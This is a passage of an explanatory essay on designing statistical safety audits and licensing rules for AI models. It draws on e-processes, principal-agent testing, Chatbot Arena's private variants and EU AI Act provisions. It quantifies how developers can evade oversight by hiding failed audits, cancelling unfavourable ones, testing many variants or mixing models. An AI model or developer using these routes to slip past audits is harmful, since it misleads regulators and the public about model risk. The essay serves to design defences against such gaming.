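Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. After *T* audits there are at most 2^*T* − 1 situations in which the developer could have submitted a version, and the auditor can divide the permitted risk among them. In a simulation with up to 15 mostly beneficial updates, dividing the risk equally led to two approvals on average, while a method that reuses the risk allotted to successful tests and accounts for similarities between versions led to 5.5.

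A programme that ends at the first pass is simpler. A developer that reaches the fourth audit has learned only that three versions failed. It could have decided in advance what to submit if that happened, so the fourth version can't be tuned to the prompts. The audits are still not independent, so the auditor has to add the risks of the earlier audits instead of using the product in the stagewise formula. This raises C's p-value only from 0.086 to 0.088.

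If the auditor also reveals the number of failures, there are about 7.5 million ways to fail three audits of 200 prompts. If 5% is divided by that number, even a perfect fourth audit would not be significant. A developer that sees the prompts themselves can train the model to pass. Annex VII requires notified bodies to give detailed reasons for a refusal. These reasons help a developer repair its model but make it unsafe to reuse the same test.

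### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers testing many versions and publishing one comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test several unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

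If 27 variants, each with a true failure rate of 5%, went through the 200-prompt audit once, the chance of at least one pass would be 51%. With 43 variants, it would be 68%.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. It is less clear how much a company could gain from more variants, because one passage in the paper reports that simulated testing of 10 variants added about 100 points, and another that 20 variants added about 50.

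The site's operators dispute this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but picking the higher of two noisy scores still biases the result upward. If the margins, about 20 points either way, were 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would shrink both the margins and the bias.

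Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit private variants to perhaps three at a time. The rules have since changed, but not in those ways. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena still allows multiple variants and reports their results privately. A company can also withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once a model is public, however, the company can't stop the test, and a score from private testing counts as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Both versions require a company that wants a leaderboard score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

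Requiring new votes is a sensible fix if the final score uses only those votes. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new ones to 2,000 old ones would only halve the bias. Similarly, an AI developer could use private tests to choose a variant, which would then be audited on fresh prompts. A borderline variant would then have a 2.6% chance of passing, no matter how many others the developer had tried, as long as the developer got only one attempt at the final audit.

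## Whether failed audits are recorded and what developers gain by repeating them

Every method covered so far depends on the auditor knowing about all the audits. Developer C had 11, 9 and 12 failures in its first three audits of 200 prompts and passed the fourth with 3. If C does not disclose the first three, every measure becomes more favourable to C.

| Measure | All four audits disclosed | Only the fourth disclosed |
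|---|---|---|
| Stagewise p-value | 0.086 | 0.009 |
| Repeated p-value, halving schedule | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| P-value from pooled prompts | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Bettor's wealth, starting from $1 | $0.00025 | $29 |
| Probability of compliance, uniform prior | 77% | 99% |

An e-process's guarantee holds whatever the developer's reason for stopping, but only if the bettor keeps playing with the same money. When C hides a bad audit, the bettor in effect starts again with a new dollar. With a borderline model, about one audit in 110 ends with the bettor above $20, so a developer with enough secret attempts will eventually get such a result.

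An auditor who can't rule out two hidden failures should not accept the fourth audit as a pass, because two would put C's p-value above 5%. A stricter test makes hidden failures matter less. An audit of 800 prompts with a pass mark of 20 passes a borderline model only 0.028% of the time, so even 100 secret attempts would produce a false pass less than 3% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 87% of the time. But the regulator has to guess how many attempts a developer might make, which depends on what an audit costs and what a pass is worth.

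### What a bad model can earn

Stephen Bates and colleagues built a model of this problem in 2022, with a drug regulator and a pharmaceutical company as the main example. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, describe how it works. The regulator announces an entry cost *C* and a menu of reward functions. A company that wants to enter pays *C*, picks a reward function *R* and runs its trial. It then receives *R*(*X*), where *X* is the trial's data. The company may know how good its product is, but the regulator doesn't. To keep bad products out, the regulator offers only rewards that satisfy

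$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[R(X)] \le C \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in the null hypothesis}$$

Dividing both sides by *C* shows that the reward per dollar of entry cost has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. This makes it an e-value, the single-experiment version of the bettor's wealth. A company with a bad product is betting its entry cost, and the regulator sets the rewards so that the company gets back, on average, no more than that cost.

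Suppose entry costs $1 million and the regulator lets the value of a licence grow with the evidence, perhaps by allowing a wider release. If the licence is worth $1 million times the bettor's wealth, developer A would earn about $11 million with its 4 failures. A developer with 11 failures in a single audit would earn about $15,000. A developer with a borderline model would earn $1 million on average and so make no profit on average.

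Most certificates are all or nothing. If a pass is worth *R* and a borderline model passes with probability *α*, the condition becomes *αR* ≤ *C*, or *α* ≤ *C*/*R*. With a pass mark of 4 failures in 200, *α* is 2.64%, so auditing a borderline model becomes profitable once a pass is worth more than about 38 times *C*, the cost of an attempt.

If the developer pays the full cost every time, repeating the audit doesn't help, because each further attempt has the same expected loss as the first, whether or not anyone hears about it. But much of the cost may come before the first audit, and later audits may be cheap. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 preparing a model for certification and $10,000 on each audit. The table shows how much a pass must be worth for submitting the model to pay off on average.

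| Rules | Model with a 2% failure rate | Model with a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, pass mark 4 | $0.81 million | $19.3 million |
| Up to 4 audits, pass mark 4 | $0.53 million | $5.3 million |
| Up to 10 audits, pass mark 4 | $0.52 million | $2.5 million |
| No limit, pass mark 4 | $0.52 million | $0.88 million |
| Up to 4 audits, halving schedule | $0.64 million | $24 million |
| No limit, halving schedule, failures hidden | $0.52 million | $1.6 million |

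With no limit on audits, the borderline model needs about 38 attempts on average. These cost $378,000, and adding the $500,000 gives the $0.88 million in the table.

If a pass is worth $10 million, allowing only one audit deters the developer of a borderline model from seeking a pass, but allowing four does not. The halving schedule restores the deterrent and costs a good developer little. It stops working if developers can conceal failed audits, because a developer who takes each failed model to a new auditor faces the first audit's pass mark of 3 every time. The value of a pass at which the developer breaks even then drops from $24 million to $1.6 million.

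Chugg and colleagues extend the theory to developers who can stop whenever they like. In their model, a company pays once to enter and nothing for later rounds, and its reward depends on all the data since it entered. Bates and colleagues' sequential version can charge for each round, but it needs a fixed number of rounds. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the regulator pays the reward at the end, bad entrants can't expect a profit under any stopping strategy if and only if the reward divided by the entry fee *C* is an e-process. Developer C's licence after four audits would then be worth $250. If the developer could abandon its losing record and enter again without paying, a borderline model would get another bet worth $1 million on average.

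The regulator can also pay out in stages, by granting a reward the first time the bettor's wealth reaches each of several milestones. If the reward at wealth *a*ⱼ is *r*ⱼ, the rule is

$$\sum_j \frac{r_j}{a_j} \le C$$

because a bad model reaches *a*ⱼ with probability at most 1/*a*ⱼ. With an entry cost of $1 million, the regulator could grant a limited release worth $10 million at a wealth of $20, and a wider one worth another $50 million at $100. Each uses up half of the allowance. The developer keeps the limited release even if later audits go badly, so milestones suit permissions that a regulator would find hard to take back.

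### Choosing a threshold with incentives in mind

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, ask which p-value threshold a regulator should choose if companies respond to it strategically. In their model, each company knows how effective its product is, but the regulator knows only how effectiveness varies across products. A company decides whether to apply and how many people to test its product on, paying a fixed cost plus a cost per person. It applies once and doesn't falsify its results.

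The best threshold depends on a critical value, at which a company whose product is exactly as good as existing ones would break even by applying. If the threshold is stricter than this, every company with a worse product would lose money by applying and stays out, so there are no false approvals, but some companies with good products stay out too. Loosening the threshold to the critical value brings in some of those companies without admitting any bad products, so the best threshold is never stricter than the critical value. Loosening it further lets in more good products but also some bad ones.

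A product exactly at the baseline passes with probability *α* whatever the trial's size, so its maker would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical threshold is therefore the cost of that trial, including the fixed cost, divided by the value of approval. Hossain and colleagues estimated this threshold from public figures for three types of drug and found that the usual 0.05 was about right for a drug with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the usual rule discourages some effective but less profitable drugs. The match with 0.05 is rough, because their revenue estimates for cancer drugs range from $1.5 billion to $50 billion.

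By the same reasoning, tests should be stricter when a pass is worth more. Hossain and colleagues answer that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because the market and later monitoring would expose it. That is less reassuring for AI models, because few customers could tell from their own use whether a model gives harmful answers 6% of the time or 4%.

In the example where a pass is worth $10 million, the critical threshold is 5.1% if the developer gets one audit (510,000 / 10,000,000), but it has to fall to about 0.1% (10,000 / 9,500,000) if the developer can buy as many audits as it likes for $10,000 each. Hossain and colleagues note that their approach discourages companies from fishing for a good result only to the extent that collecting data is expensive. Running 200 more prompts usually costs far less than recruiting 200 more patients.

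The prediction of no false approvals also depends on developers knowing their models' failure rates. A developer who wrongly believes that its model has a 2% failure rate will submit it, and then the only protection is the test's own error rate. I would keep a limit on false passes even if the incentives look right in theory.

In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) show how a regulator can learn something about what developers believe by offering a menu of contracts, each with its own pass threshold, entry cost and reward. If the menu is designed well, a developer who thinks its model is probably good picks a different contract from one who has doubts. A developer's private test results would then affect its choice, even if it never disclosed them. But Shi and colleagues state that in their setting, developers register experiments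 in advance or outsiders verify the data. Developers can choose only whether to take part and on what terms. The theory assumes that a record of audits already exists, so it can't replace one.

### Standards that no incentive scheme can enforce perfectly

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this framework to AI. They ask when a regulator who sees only a model's outputs on a finite sample can keep out every provider that breaks a standard and still make it worthwhile for every compliant one to enter. They prove that a suitable set of licences exists if and only if the set of non-compliant output distributions is closed and convex. Convex means that randomly switching between two non-compliant models always gives a non-compliant result.

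A single cap on the failure rate satisfies this condition. A mixture of a model with a 6% failure rate and one with an 8% rate fails between 6% and 8% of the time, which is still too often. A checklist of several requirements may not satisfy the condition. Suppose the standard requires a failure rate below 5% on medical questions and also on legal ones. One model fails on 8% of medical questions and 1% of legal ones, and another does the reverse. A service that picks one of them at random for each question has a failure rate of 4.5% on both subjects, so it complies.

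No licence scheme can admit this service and exclude both models. The expected value of any licence to the service is the average of its expected values to the two models:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[\pi] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_1[\pi] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_2[\pi]$$

If neither model can recover the entry fee, the service can't either. Singh and colleagues treat such mixing as a way to get around the rules without improving the underlying models. That seems debatable, since the service's users would get harmful answers less than 5% of the time on each subject. A regulator could ban all such mixtures, which would exclude some compliant providers, or replace the checklist with a weighted average.

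When the condition holds, an ordinary hypothesis test can determine the licences if its false-pass rate is *C*/*R*, the entry fee divided by the maximum licence value. Singh and colleagues also give a sequential version, in which the licence's value is the fee multiplied by a bettor's wealth, up to the cap. They tested this approach on an image dataset in which most water birds appear against water. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence for a model trained to rely less on the background reached the full 250. The licence for an ordinary model, which often relied on the background, was worth less than the fee. As in the other models, these guarantees concern a provider's expected profit from entering and do not limit how often a determined or badly informed provider comes back.

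### What the rules require developers to disclose

The European Commission's text of Annex VII to the EU AI Act requires a developer applying to a notified body for a certificate to declare in writing "that the same application has not been lodged with any other notified body". The developer must declare this for both its quality management system and its technical documentation. This stops it from applying to several assessors at once and keeping the best result. The rule is weaker against applying to them one after another, because a developer that has changed its model can argue that the new application is not the same one.

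Annex VII does not ask applicants to list earlier refusals. The technical documentation may fill some of the gap, because Annex IV of the Act requires test logs and signed, dated test reports, but it is less clear whether a developer must include reports on versions it has since replaced. Article 53 of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a manufacturer to disclose any earlier refusal of the same assessment by another notified body, and whether it withdrew an application before a decision. An equivalent sentence in Annex VII would give an AI assessor much of the information it needs.

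For now, the AI Act leaves most of this to the assessors. *Article 45*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires notified bodies to report refusals to the national authority that oversees them and to tell the other notified bodies which certificates they have refused. They must also share relevant information about negative results with bodies that assess similar systems. A second assessor should therefore learn that C had been refused elsewhere. But the article does not mention applications that a developer withdraws before a decision, which leaves the same loophole as cancelling an audit partway through: a developer who sees an assessment going badly could withdraw and leave no refusal to report.

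The public may never hear of a refusal, because Article 45 requires the notified bodies to protect confidential information and does not require them to publish refusals. By contrast, the Council of the European Union (2026) text of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, requires the EU's AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliance for the systems it supervises, including the names of the parties and any penalties.

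The Omnibus also delays the rules under which assessors could refuse a system. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 45 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, few kinds of system will need a notified body. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones that involve a notified body among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The others that need one are products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law.

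New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what happens when companies control publication. Employers who use automated hiring tools must post a summary of the most recent bias audit. The law doesn't require them to post earlier ones, so an employer with four audits could publish only the fourth. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Nearly all of those audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and 0.8 is a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases.

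Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that employers hid bad audits. Employers with fair tools may be more willing to have them audited. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, since it gives employers considerable discretion to decide that. Nobody outside the companies can tell these explanations apart without a list of the audits that took place, and the law does not create one.

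### Legitimate retests and confidential results

Developers can reasonably object to a rule that counts every failure against them. Good models sometimes fail by bad luck, and an audit can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a bug in the scoring program or the auditor connecting to the wrong version.

Drug makers raised similar points in *USA v Barr Laboratories*, the 1993 case behind the phrase "testing into compliance". Judge Alfred Wolin allowed retesting. If an investigation shows that the laboratory made a mistake, a retest can replace the original result. If the failure came from the manufacturing process, the first result was genuine, and further tests can't improve the batch. The ruling also called for a procedure that sets in advance when testing ends and the company decides whether to reject the batch. An AI audit programme with a maximum number of looks also sets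 a stopping point in advance.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a mistake. Developers have every reason to look for errors in audits they failed and none to look for them in audits they passed. Suppose that a developer can find an excuse to cancel half of its failed audits, and that each cancelled audit is repeated without going on the record. A borderline model's chance of a false pass, *P*, then satisfies

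$$P = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,P$$

With *α* at 2.64%, *P* is 5.2%, almost double the stated risk. If the auditor cancels audits for technical faults without knowing their results, passes and failures are equally likely to be cancelled and the risk stays at 2.64%. The person who decides whether an audit was faulty should therefore not know the score. Where that is impossible, the auditor can apply the same checks to passes as to failures and keep the cancelled results on file.

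Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing failed audits in full. A detailed report could show attackers which prompts produce harmful answers, or reveal how a developer built its safeguards. Journalists and competitors might also treat one failure as proof that a model is dangerous, although even a model with a 2% failure rate fails more than a third of its audits. If developers expected this, some would avoid voluntary audits.

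An advantage of stagewise ordering is that it needs very little information about failed audits. For C's first three audits, the auditor needs to know only that they took place, that C failed them, and that each had a 2.64% chance of passing a borderline model. The counts of 11, 9 and 12 can stay private, whereas a pooled p-value or a bettor's wealth depends on the counts, or at least on a summary of them. A public register could therefore list each audit's date, size, pass mark and outcome without the prompts, the responses or the number of failures. Developers would still lose some privacy, since customers would see that C had failed three times. A regulator who thought that too harsh could keep the register confidential and publish only the final p-value.

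The register has to cover every attempt that could have ended in a certificate, but not the tests developers run for themselves, since these don't affect the risk of a final audit on fresh prompts. The simplest way to ensure that every attempt is recorded is for the auditor to enter each audit before releasing any prompts to the model. Competing auditors need to share one register, or a developer can start again with each of them.
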